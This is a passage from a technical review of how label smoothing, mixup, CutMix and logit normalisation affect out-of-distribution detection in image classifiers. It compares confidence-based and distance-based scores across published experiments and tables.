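Smoothing moved the drawings up the ranking relative to the photographs, as in the example where the OOD gap shrinks too little. More drawings were accepted, including more of those classified correctly. The transformer showed the same pattern, and the share of drawings accepted rose from 6.2% to 16.2% at a smoothing strength of 0.3.

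These results suggest that label smoothing is one reason energy did so badly on many downloaded networks in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. Xia and colleagues checked the published training code for EfficientNet, Swin, ConvNeXt and DeiT and found that all four use label smoothing. Energy fell furthest behind MSP on networks from the first three families. But several of these training recipes also mix images, which could explain some of the gap.

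A correction applied after training removed most of the damage to selective classification. It subtracts the average logit from each logit, divides the results by their p-norm (a generalisation of the L1 and L2 norms), and uses the largest value as the score. Among images with similar MSP, this lowers the score of those with large maximum logits, which tend to be the mistakes in a smoothed network. The correction made little difference to networks trained on one-hot labels, where the maximum logit does not help identify mistakes in this way. It may not restore OOD detection, since unfamiliar images need not behave like misclassified familiar ones.

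### Early results on OOD detection

*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Cheon, 2020) was the first direct test of how label smoothing affects OOD detection. Lee and Cheon trained WideResNets on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 150 epochs at a range of smoothing strengths, including 0.001 and 0.1. The OOD sets included MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. AUROC fell at every strength, and fell further as the strength increased.

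On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the steep drops in detection began roughly where more smoothing stopped improving calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. At the strength that gave the best calibration, accuracy was higher than without smoothing but detection was already worse, so someone choosing a strength by accuracy and calibration would not have noticed the loss.

Lee and Cheon plot these results without listing the values, so the size of the drop is hard to state. They also don't name the score they used, but it was probably MSP, because they followed the published code for outlier exposure, a method that trains on outliers with uniform targets.

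Lee and Cheon also base their explanation on outlier exposure. The smoothed loss is (1 − a) times the ordinary loss plus a times the cross-entropy with a uniform target. Outlier exposure applies that second term to outliers, so they read smoothing as outlier exposure applied to ID images, which trains the network to treat familiar images as unfamiliar.

The algebra is right, but the analogy explains only why ID confidence falls, not why OOD confidence doesn't fall as far. The two terms add up to a single target that still gives the correct class 91% of the probability, so the network does not learn to be unsure about ID images as it does about outliers.

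Smoothing doesn't always harm logit-based scores. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, using the maximum logit. Smoothing raised AUROC from 95.7% to 97.1% and cut FPR95 from 20.9% to 8.1%. The uneven-fit explanation may account for this exception. The network classifies over 99% of the digits correctly, so nearly all of them can reach the same target, and few are left in the low-scoring tail that determines FPR95. However, the result comes from one easy pair of datasets, and Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

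In the newest measurements, Krumpl and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained with Mixup, CutMix or a recipe combining several methods have a narrower range of maximum logits, with more overlap between ID and OOD images. A cap on the logit gap would produce this, but image mixing also softens the labels, so these results don't isolate the effect of label smoothing.

### Soft labels from a teacher

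Lee and Cheon's second experiment suggests that how a soft label divides probability among the wrong classes also matters. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns from the class probabilities a trained teacher network assigns to each image. Label smoothing is the special case in which the teacher gives every class the same probability for every image.

Students trained by ordinary teachers had about the same AUROC as their teachers on each OOD set. Lee and Cheon then fine-tuned CIFAR-10 teachers on outliers and trained new students on the teachers' outputs for ID images only. The students inherited the improvement although they had never seen an outlier. These are the results for a teacher fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet:

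| OOD set | Teacher (WideResNet) | WideResNet student | DenseNet student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 84.3% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.2% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| SVHN | 94.2% | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| LSUN | 99.99% | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.99% | 99.78% | 99.83% |

The DenseNet has a different architecture and about half as many parameters, so the student doesn't need to resemble the teacher. Distillation also recovered the accuracy lost by training on outliers. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 76.6% for the original network, 75.6% for the teacher and 76.8% for the student.

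A teacher's soft label for a dog can give more probability to "cat" than to "truck", while label smoothing gives both the same probability. Liang and colleagues found that such spread among the logits of the wrong classes helps to identify ID images, so uniform smoothing may remove useful information. But a teacher also varies its confidence from image to image. A clear picture may get a nearly one-hot label, which allows a large gap between the correct class's logit and the others. The experiment changes both properties at once, so it can't separate their effects.

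### Tighter clusters and better distance scores

The optimal gap also constrains the features. If all the training images in a class reach the same gaps, their feature vectors must agree in every direction that affects the differences between logits. With one-hot labels, images in the same class can keep spreading out, because larger gaps always lower the loss. The smoothed loss doesn't constrain features along directions that no logit depends on, so it doesn't guarantee compact clusters in the full feature space.

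In *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) built on an earlier visual finding that smoothing produces tight clusters. They hypothesised that smoothing draws all features closer together, and that features of the same class approach each other faster than those of different classes. If ID images also move towards the training features faster than OOD images do, a nearest-neighbour score should improve.

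Bahri and colleagues support this with a theorem about a simplified geometry. ID features fill a convex region, and smoothing pulls them towards a point inside it. OOD features lie outside the region and move towards its boundary by a smaller factor. Under some further conditions on the sample size and the density, the ratio of an OOD point's k-NN distance to an ID point's then increases. For example, if an ID distance of 1 shrinks to 0.2 and an OOD distance of 3 shrinks to 1.5, the ratio rises from 3 to 7.5. The theorem assumes that ID features contract faster and does not derive this from the loss. They observed the faster contraction in plots of nearest-neighbour distances for two pairs of datasets.

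Their score takes the Euclidean distance to the nearest training image at several layers, including the logits, divides each by its average on training data, and averages the results. They compared networks trained with a = 0.1 and without smoothing, repeating each test five times. Smoothing raised AUROC on 26 of 31 pairs of training and test sets. These are some of the results, with their MSP baseline:

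| Training set | OOD set | Nearest neighbour, no smoothing | Nearest neighbour, smoothing | MSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 72.2% | 85.5% | 82.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 75.5% | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 96.9% | 99.7% | 69.7% |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | CIFAR-10 | 60.5% | 69.2% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.3% | 59.8% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 38.4% | 38.1% | 72.5% |

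The gains on SVHN are large, but the CIFAR-10 results are poor with or without smoothing. The networks were small and trained for only 10 or 20 epochs, which limits how far the results carry over to modern classifiers. More smoothing raised AUROC up to a point that varied with the data, then lowered it.

Rabin, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition*, tested larger networks with longer training. They trained ResNets for 500 epochs, with and without smoothing of 0.1, and used the distance from z to the nearest class mean as the score. They also measured the cosine between class means, which is lower when the classes are further apart in angle, and the cosine between ID test images and their own class mean, which is higher when the classes are tighter. Each cell gives the value without smoothing, then with it.

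| Known classes / unknown classes | AUROC | Cosine between class means | Cosine to own class mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, six classes / other four | 68% → 73% | 0.58 → 0.23 | 0.87 → 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 65% → 80% | 0.58 → 0.21 | 0.84 → 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 55% → 74% | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.70 → 0.71 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 100 classes / other 100 | 53% → 68% | 0.73 → 0.37 | 0.77 → 0.71 |
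| Aircraft, 35 families / other 35 | 65% → 57% | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.92 → 0.86 |

Separation between the classes explains these results better than compactness does. On Tiny ImageNet, the classes became looser but also moved far apart, and detection improved. On the aircraft images, which look very alike, the classes became looser without moving apart, and detection got worse. Classification accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less in every case, so the gains in detection did not come from better classification.

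The baseline networks had no regularisation, not even weight decay, and some of them barely beat chance. When Rabin and colleagues added smoothing to a network that already used CutMix and weight decay, AUROC rose only from 89% to 90% in a single run. Part of the benefit of smoothing may therefore overlap with that of other methods.

### Do the scores move in opposite directions?

Lee and Cheon's result and that of Bahri and colleagues are together the clearest early case of a regulariser that harms confidence scores and helps distance scores, but they come from different networks. Bahri and colleagues report MSP only once for each pair of datasets, so their table doesn't show how smoothing changed it. Lee and Cheon report no distance score, and Rabin and colleagues report neither MSP nor energy. None of these studies shows both effects on the same pair of smoothed and unsmoothed networks.

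The effect of smoothing may also not depend on whether a score uses logits or features. Bahri and colleagues computed nearest-neighbour distances at each layer separately for seven pairs of datasets. Smoothing improved detection based on distances between logit vectors for all seven pairs. For CelebA against CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC from 47.4% to 56.6% at the logits and from 71.7% to 76.0% at the last hidden layer.

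Logits can therefore become more useful for measuring distance even if the largest logit becomes a less useful measure of confidence. Suppose nearly all the training images have a gap of about 4.5. An OOD image with a gap of 6 has an MSP of 0.98, above the typical 0.91, so MSP ranks it as more familiar than the training images. A distance score ranks it as less familiar because it lies away from them. Smoothing could improve distance scores and worsen MSP in this way, but showing that it does would require the logits of OOD images from matched networks.

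### The plain feature norm

No one appears to have published a test of the plain feature norm as an OOD score under label smoothing alone. In the nearest work, *FedLAS*, Bahavan et al. (2026) use the norm to adapt the amount of smoothing to each image, aiming to improve calibration. They found that the L1 norm varies between training images even where the softmax probabilities are almost all close to 1, and that difficult images tend to have low norms.

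The optimal gap gives a rough estimate of feature length. Suppose the ten-class network has reached neural collapse, with no biases and weight rows of length 1. A feature vector of length ‖z‖ that points along the correct row then produces a gap of (10/9)‖z‖, because its cosine with every other row is −1/9. A gap of 4.51 therefore requires a length of 4.06. Every training image that meets the target has this length, and lengthening the features of easy images no longer lowers the loss.

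Among ID images, the norm would then carry less information about which ones are easy for the network to classify. Focal loss weakens the same reward, and it made the norm a worse score in Zhang and Xiang's experiment. Smoothing could therefore make the norm a worse score while improving distance scores, although both use the same feature vector. But the result also depends on the length of OOD features, which the loss does not determine.

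## Mixup, CutMix and modern training recipes

Label smoothing softens every label in the same way. Mixup and CutMix also soften labels, but they combine images too, so each label reflects the images that were combined. Both are common in modern training recipes because they raise accuracy. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) report in *CutMix* that the method reduced a ResNet-50's ImageNet error from 23.7% to 21.4%, while mixup reduced it to 22.6%.

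### How to blend two images

Both methods pick two training images at random and draw a share λ between 0 and 1. Mixup then averages the images pixel by pixel, and the labels in the same proportion:

image = λ · (first image) + (1 − λ) · (second image)

label = λ · (first label) + (1 − λ) · (second label)

CutMix uses the same formula for the label but pastes a rectangle from the second image over the first. The rectangle covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image's area, so each side is √(1 − λ) times the corresponding side of the image.

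Suppose the first image shows a dog, the second shows a cat, both are 224 pixels square, and λ is 0.6. With mixup, a pixel with brightness 200 in the dog picture and 100 in the cat picture becomes 160. With CutMix, a square of about 142 by 142 pixels from the cat picture replaces the same region of the dog picture. Both methods label the result 0.6 "dog" and 0.4 "cat".

The share λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where α controls how even the blends are. With α = 0.2, a typical value for mixup, about 42% of the blends take more than 99% of their weight from one image. Yun and colleagues use α = 1, which makes all values of λ equally likely, so only 2% of their blends are that uneven.

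### Why the logits shrink

The cross-entropy loss for the dog-and-cat blend is −0.6 log p_dog − 0.4 log p_cat. As with label smoothing, it is lowest when the probabilities match the label, which requires the "dog" logit to exceed the "cat" logit by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. At that point the loss is 0.67. A network that gave "dog" 99% and "cat" 1% would have a loss of 1.85. The best gap depends on the share of the first image:

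| Share of the first image | Best gap between the two logits |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |
| 100% | No limit |

A clean image could still get a very large logit gap, but the network would have to distinguish it from an image mixed with 1% of another, for which widening the gap beyond 4.60 raises the loss. With CutMix, a 1% patch is only 22 pixels wide and may show only sky, although the label still gives 1% to the patch's class. A network that can't estimate λ precisely minimises its expected loss by making less confident predictions, which keeps its gaps on clean images modest.

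Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) note in *RegMixup* that mixup practically never trains a network on a clean image, because the mixing weight λ is almost never exactly 0 or 1. They trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with and without mixup, took 1,000 pairs of images from different classes, and blended each pair in 20 proportions. They measured the entropy of the predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. The network trained without mixup had low entropy at every proportion. The mixup network had higher entropy at almost all of them, including for nearly clean images.

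Pinto and colleagues argue that mixup harms detection because networks trained with it are unsure about ID and OOD images alike. With entropy as the score, mixup lowered AUROC in 11 of their 12 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The largest drop for CIFAR-10 was from 96.0% to 87.5%, with SVHN as the OOD dataset.

They say this contradicts *On Mixup Training* (2019), which found that mixup made networks trained on STL-10 photographs much less confident about unseen classes and random noise. The two findings can both be true, because lower confidence on OOD images improves detection only if confidence on ID images falls less.

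### Confidence and distance scores on the same networks

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with and without mixup and applied both kinds of score to each. This matched comparison is missing for label smoothing. The table gives the reported averages for OOD images from CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365.

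| Score | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, mixup | Change | FPR95, ordinary → mixup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 88.05% | 84.44% | −3.61 | 37.2% → 78.1% |
| Energy | 88.74% | 73.40% | −15.34 | 40.7% → 88.2% |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 91.26% | 93.80% | +2.54 | 31.2% → 27.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 89.55% | 91.31% | +1.76 | 41.0% → 38.4% |

Here the two confidence scores got worse and the two distance scores got better. MSP's decline is consistent with Pinto and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, where mixup reduced the entropy score's detection performance by an average of 3.7 points.

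The gain for k-NN seems to be overstated. The paper's figures for the six test sets average 91.08% without mixup and 92.81% with it, a gain of 1.7 points rather than the reported 2.54. But k-NN improved on all six. The Mahalanobis score was less consistent, rising from 92.0% to 99.2% on MNIST and falling from 94.4% to 90.0% on Textures.

Energy lost over four times as much AUROC as MSP. One possible reason is that smaller logits increase the relative weight of −log MSP, the part of the energy score that makes uncertain inputs look more familiar. Choi and colleagues do not report results for the maximum logit, which would help to test this.

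Some scores that use the feature vector also got worse. NCI, which combines the feature norm with how well z lines up with the classifier's weights, fell from 90.5% to 82.0%. fDBD, which is based on distances to the classifier's decision boundaries, fell to 20.5%. A result so far below chance may indicate an implementation problem, especially as Krumpl and colleagues found that fDBD was one of the most stable detectors.

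The size of these changes may not carry over to ordinary mixup. Choi and colleagues describe one version that blends two images and another that blends twenty and softens labels far more.

### One architecture trained in 56 ways

Krumpl and colleagues tested many more training methods while keeping the architecture and the training images the same. They collected 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet:

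- One used the original recipe.
- Fifteen used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to raise its loss.
- Twenty-two used some form of data augmentation, including mixup and CutMix.
- Seven used contrastive or self-supervised learning.
- Ten used modern recipes that combine several methods.
- One had random filters that training left unchanged.

Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each network. They retuned the detectors' adjustable settings for each one, so the results don't simply reflect settings chosen for older networks. The eight OOD test sets were the five standard near and far sets for ImageNet, plus MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a collection of synthetic images.

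Averaged over detectors and test sets, detection improved with accuracy up to the original recipe's 76.2% and got slightly worse beyond it. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. Over all 56 networks it was 0.04, which obscures this difference.

The correlation between accuracy and detection comes mainly from adversarial training. With alterations of at most 0.05 in L2 distance, the average AUROC was 88.9%, the same as with no alteration. At a distance of 5, accuracy fell to 56.2% and AUROC to 74.5%. Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training also compresses the gaps between logits. Since strong alterations harm both accuracy and detection, the correlation is weak evidence that accuracy itself improves detection.

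The fall is also less a matter of accuracy than of the recipe:

| Training | Accuracy | Average FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original recipe | 76.2% | 42.1% |
| AutoAugment (alters images, keeps labels) | 77.5% | 40.2% |
| AugMix (alters images, keeps labels) | 77.6% | 40.8% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 52.9% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 58.9% |
| TorchVision 2 (combined recipe) | 80.9% | 62.9% |

AutoAugment, AugMix and mixup reached almost the same accuracy, but only mixup made detection worse. This suggests that mixing the images and labels harms detection, although other training methods can harm it too. A network trained with a supervised contrastive loss had an FPR95 of 63.4% at 77.4% accuracy. The TorchVision 2 network had an average AUROC of 74.3%, about the same as the 74.5% of the adversarially trained network with 56.2% accuracy.

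The CutMix result conflicts with Yun and colleagues' claim that CutMix improves OOD detection. Their evidence came from CIFAR-100, and the two papers also used different detectors and test sets, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most.

### The match between detector and network

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to measure how much different factors contributed to the variation in AUROC. The group of test sets accounted for 34.22% of the variance, the network for 9.69% and the detector for 7.08%. The interaction between network and detector accounted for 21.05%, more than their separate effects combined.

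An interaction means that the ranking of detectors changes with the network. If detector A beats detector B by 10 points on one network and loses by 10 points on another, the two are equal on average, but the choice between them makes a 10-point difference on each network. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors do poorly, the interaction's share of the variance rose to about a third.

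SCALE, the energy score with rescaled features, had the best average rank among the 21 detectors, 5.15. But its results varied a lot, and it did best or nearly best on the original recipe, which researchers usually use to test new detectors. GRAM came second with an average rank of 6.54 and was much steadier, losing only 1.74 points of AUROC on average relative to the original recipe. It checks whether the activations within each of many layers throughout the network are related to each other as they are for training images.

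Not all scores based on the classifier's output declined at high accuracy. GEN, a kind of entropy computed from the softmax probabilities, barely declined, and KLM, which also uses those probabilities, did not decline. However, KLM was one of the weaker detectors, so its stability is of limited use.

### Correctly and wrongly classified images

A detector may score ID images low because the classifier misclassifies them. To measure this, Krumpl and colleagues split the ID images by whether the network classified them correctly. The table summarises the AUROCs over the 56 networks.

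| Score | Correct ID against OOD | Wrong ID against OOD | Correct ID against wrong ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

MSP is the best of the three when the classifier is right and by far the worst when the classifier is wrong. GRAM's scores are almost unrelated to whether the classifier is right.

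These figures also show that higher accuracy directly improves detection only slightly. The AUROC for all ID images is the average of the first two columns, weighted by the share of images the network classifies correctly. One more percentage point of accuracy would therefore raise MSP's AUROC by only 0.23 points if nothing else changed. TorchVision 2's 4.7-point accuracy gain over the original recipe would add about 1.1 points of AUROC, which the recipe's other effects can easily outweigh.

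Averaged over all detectors, AUROC was about 10 points higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, but this difference almost disappeared in the mixup and CutMix networks. Overall detection also got worse, so the difference probably shrank mainly because AUROC fell for correctly classified images. Xia and colleagues observed a similar effect with label smoothing, which lowered the top logit mostly for correct predictions.

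### What happens inside the network

Krumpl and colleagues compared four of the networks in detail to find out why detection gets worse. These were trained with the original recipe, mixup, CutMix and the TorchVision 2 recipe, which includes both kinds of mixing as well as label smoothing, stronger augmentation and averaged weights.

On ImageNet test images, the variance and average L2 norm of the features fell at each step from the original recipe to TorchVision 2. With mixup and CutMix, the features also varied along fewer directions. The share of activations close to zero was more than a hundred times as high in the TorchVision 2 network as in the original.

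The overlap between the maximum logits of ID and OOD images also grew at each step. These are the FPR95 values with the iNaturalist plants as the OOD set:

| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original recipe | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| Mixup | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52% | 88.55% |

Shrinking all logits uniformly would not change the FPR95 of the maximum logit, so the maximum logits of ID images must have fallen relative to those of OOD images.

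ReAct relies on a difference between activations on ID and OOD images. In the original network, every unit has nearly the same average activation on ID images, while activations on OOD images are lower on average but more uneven. ReAct caps activations at a threshold, which removes more from the uneven OOD features, and then computes a logit-based score. This activation pattern changes step by step under mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2. ReAct had about half the error of the maximum logit on the original network, but did worse than the maximum logit on TorchVision 2.

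The TorchVision 2 network is also severely underconfident. Its calibration error, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, is 41 percentage points, compared with 4 for the original recipe. The network misclassifies 19% of the images, so overconfidence can account for at most 19 of those points. But calibration was only weakly related to detection performance across the 56 networks, with a rank correlation of −0.17, and most of that correlation was due to adversarial training.

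Krumpl and colleagues conclude that k-NN, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis score are more robust to these changes because they don't depend on how large the activations are. Choi and colleagues found a stronger result on CIFAR-10, where distance scores improved. The four networks differ in more than one respect, so comparing each with the next does not isolate the effect of each method.

Krumpl and colleagues measured the average feature norm of ID images, but they did not measure it for OOD images or test the plain norm as a detector. The shorter ID features are consistent with the smaller logits, but if OOD features shortened by the same factor, the norm would detect OOD images as well as before. The drop in NCI is the closest evidence that the norm becomes a worse detector under mixup, but NCI also depends on the direction of z.

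To check other architectures, Krumpl and colleagues tested four vision transformers of the same size, each trained on ImageNet with a different method. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection. Again, k-NN, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis score held up fairly well, while detectors that reshape the activations got much worse. Four networks are too few to separate the effects of training and architecture.

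### Training on clean images as well

RegMixup, the method that Pinto and colleagues propose, keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds the mixup loss to it:

loss = (cross-entropy on the clean image) + η · (cross-entropy on the blend)

RegMixup worked well with η = 1. Its best value of α was 10 or 20, compared with about 0.2 for ordinary mixup, so most blends are close to half and half. The clean images have one-hot labels, which put no limit on the logit gap, while an even blend of a dog and a cat should have almost no gap between those two classes. In the blending experiment, the RegMixup network had low entropy for nearly clean images and high entropy for everything in between.

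These are the AUROCs for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs:

| Training | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 88.6% | 96.0% | 86.4% |
| Mixup | 83.2% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| RegMixup | 89.6% | 96.7% | 90.2% |

RegMixup beat ordinary training in all 12 CIFAR comparisons, so blended images need not harm confidence scores if the network also trains on clean images.

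Krumpl and colleagues' results are less favourable to RegMixup. Their RegMixup network had an average FPR95 of 45.9%, much better than mixup's 52.9% but worse than the original recipe's 42.1%. The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other. Pinto and colleagues' largest gains were on CIFAR with an entropy score, whereas Krumpl and colleagues averaged 21 detectors on ImageNet, including several that work best with the original recipe. In Pinto and colleagues' own ImageNet test, which used a deliberately difficult set called ImageNet-O, RegMixup raised AUROC only from 56.0% to 57.1%.

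Even ordinary mixing sometimes helps. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) studied classifiers that distinguish closely related classes. Training on mixed ID images improved MSP's detection of new classes similar to the known ones, but rarely helped with very different images. This may be because a new class that shares features with two known classes can resemble a blend of them, which would explain why mostly similar classes benefited.

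### Training methods without image mixing

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, seem to find more regularity than Krumpl and colleagues do. They trained VGG-13 networks on four sets of small images using three methods:

- ordinary cross-entropy with an extra output that estimates confidence
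- a loss that interpolates the prediction with the true label
- a loss that lets the network bet on a class or hold back part of its stake

In a comparison of 22 scores, all three methods showed the same broad pattern. Energy and the maximum logit were among the best scores for near-OOD images, while scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the images grew less similar to the training data.

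The results probably differ from Krumpl and colleagues' because none of the three training methods mixes images, so none affects logits as mixup and CutMix do. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, which leaves out the cases where confidence scores do worst. The training method still made some difference. With the betting loss, for example, the Mahalanobis score joined the leading group for far-OOD images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier consider their findings consistent with those of Krumpl and colleagues.

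They also tested whether the geometry of a network's features predicts which detectors suit it. They took eight measures of how far each network had progressed towards neural collapse. Networks with similar measures tended to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70. They then fitted a model to these measures on the VGG-13 networks and used it to shortlist detectors for each of a set of ResNet-18s. Compared with using any single detector throughout, using the best detector on each shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best available detector by 55% to 80%. But on 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well, so the method does not yet solve the problem of choosing a detector for networks like those Krumpl and colleagues tested.

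## Normalising logits or features during training

Label smoothing and image mixing change the labels so that very large logit gaps no longer lower the loss. Normalisation keeps one-hot labels but changes the loss so that it no longer depends on the length of the logit or feature vector.

### How longer logits lower the loss

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, write the logit vector as its length times its direction:

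f = ‖f‖ · f̂

The logit vector f can be written as ‖f‖f̂, where ‖f‖ is its L2 norm and f̂ is a vector of length 1. Increasing ‖f‖ while keeping f̂ fixed doesn't change the prediction, but it raises the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and so lowers the loss for any image the network already classifies correctly. Training can therefore keep increasing ‖f‖ after the predictions have stopped changing.

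Wei and colleagues observed this growth in a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The logit vectors grew longer for both CIFAR-10 images and SVHN house numbers, which the network had never seen, reaching average lengths of 12.80 and 10.91 by the end of training. They attribute MSP scores close to 100% in both groups to this growth. But if every logit vector grew by the same factor, MSP would rank the images much as before. The bigger problem for detection is that the ID logit vectors were only 17% longer than the OOD ones.

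### The LogitNorm loss

Their method, LogitNorm, computes the training loss in four steps:

1. Compute the logits f as usual.
2. Divide them by their length ‖f‖, which leaves only the direction.
3. Divide the result by a small constant τ, the temperature, so that every vector has length 1/τ.
4. Apply the softmax and the cross-entropy loss.

For an image of class y, this gives

loss = −log( exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σ exp(f_c / (τ‖f‖)) )

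The table compares this with the ordinary loss for three logit vectors. The first class is correct and τ is 1.

| Logits | Length | Ordinary loss | LogitNorm loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2.24 | 0.408 | 0.717 |
| (6, 3, 0) | 6.71 | 0.051 | 0.717 |
| (6, 0, 0) | 6.00 | 0.005 | 0.551 |

Tripling the logits cuts the ordinary loss to an eighth but has no effect on the LogitNorm loss. The third vector has a lower LogitNorm loss because its direction fits the label better.

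The temperature τ limits how confident the network can be during training. With ten classes and τ = 1, the correct logit can exceed the others by at most 1.05, so the correct class has a probability of at most 24%. Wei and colleagues prove a looser limit of the same kind and use it to explain why small temperatures work better. They used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which allows a gap of about 26 and a probability of almost exactly 100%. So at the temperatures people use, LogitNorm does not cap training confidence the way label smoothing does.

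At test time the scores skip steps 2 and 3 and use the raw logits, whose length can vary. Wei and colleagues show one ID and one OOD image that both had an MSP of 1.0 after ordinary training. After LogitNorm, the ID image had an MSP of 0.66 and the OOD image 0.14. The raw logits are now so short that MSP behaves much as it does at a high temperature, ranking inputs mostly by how far the top logit is above the average logit. The probabilities are far too low, with a calibration error of 67 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but fitting a single temperature afterwards reduces this to 0.4.

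### Results for MSP and energy

The original experiments used a WideResNet and six OOD test sets, most of them far-OOD. Each cell gives the average result with ordinary training, then with LogitNorm.

| Training set and measure | MSP | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 91.6% → 96.9% | 93.1% → 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, FPR95 | 49.5% → 15.7% | 26.8% → 19.1% |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 75.1% → 85.8% | 81.5% → 84.8% |
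| CIFAR-100, FPR95 | 79.8% → 58.4% | 70.9% → 65.5% |

MSP performed worse than energy before normalisation but better after it. The gains on CIFAR-100 were very uneven. FPR95 for MSP fell from 67.9% to 13.9% on cropped LSUN scenes, but only from 81.1% to 80.2% on Places365.

The energy results depend on the temperature used to compute the score. For the LogitNorm networks, Wei and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, instead of the usual 1. In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023) tested energy without a tuned temperature on three architectures and nine OOD sets, and found that LogitNorm lowered its average AUROC from 92.0% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.1% to 77.5% on CIFAR-100.

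The difference probably arises because the logit vectors are so short. Wei and colleagues measured average lengths of 1.48 for ID images and 0.49 for OOD images after LogitNorm. Two ten-class logit vectors with these lengths, each with a mean of zero, one high logit and nine equal lower ones, have energy scores of 2.47 and 2.32 at a temperature of 1. Adding 0.2 to all the OOD image's logits would raise its score above the ID image's. At a temperature of 0.1, the scores are 1.40 and 0.47, so the same shift wouldn't change which is higher.

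Later reruns differ in the size of the gains and, for energy, even in whether LogitNorm helps or hurts. Abrahao (2026), in *GEODE*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and tested them on near-OOD images. LogitNorm raised AUROC from 88.0% to 89.7% for MSP and from 87.6% to 91.0% for energy. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, got 92.3% for MSP with the same architecture and benchmark. Training length may explain some of the difference, since Ding and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and Abrahao for 200, and Abrahao reports that LogitNorm gets worse with longer training.

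### Why a penalty on length doesn't work

A simpler way to keep the logits short is to add their length to the loss:

loss = (ordinary cross-entropy) + λ‖f‖

Wei and colleagues tried this, and the supplement to *T2FNorm* tries the equivalent penalty on the length of the feature vector z. The table gives the average lengths on ID images and on OOD images (SVHN for Wei and colleagues), and MSP's AUROC over each paper's CIFAR-10 test sets.

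| Training | Vector measured | ID length | OOD length | Ratio | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Logits | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.17 | 91.6% |
| Logit-length penalty | Logits | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 73.3% |
| LogitNorm | Logits | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.02 | 96.9% |
| Ordinary | Features | 11.8 | 10.3 | 1.15 | 90.7% |
| Feature-norm penalty | Features | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.07 | 89.1% |

The logit penalty and LogitNorm shorten the ID logits by similar amounts, but LogitNorm shortens the OOD logits much more. The penalty makes both groups about six or seven times shorter, which leaves OOD logits nearly as long as ID ones. LogitNorm makes the ID logits about nine times shorter and the OOD logits 22 times shorter.

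With a penalty on the length of the logit vector, the loss still depends on that length. Each training image has an optimal length, beyond which lengthening the vector increases the penalty more than it reduces the cross-entropy. This resembles the optimal logit gap under label smoothing. The penalty does not by itself make logit vectors shorter for OOD inputs than for ID inputs.

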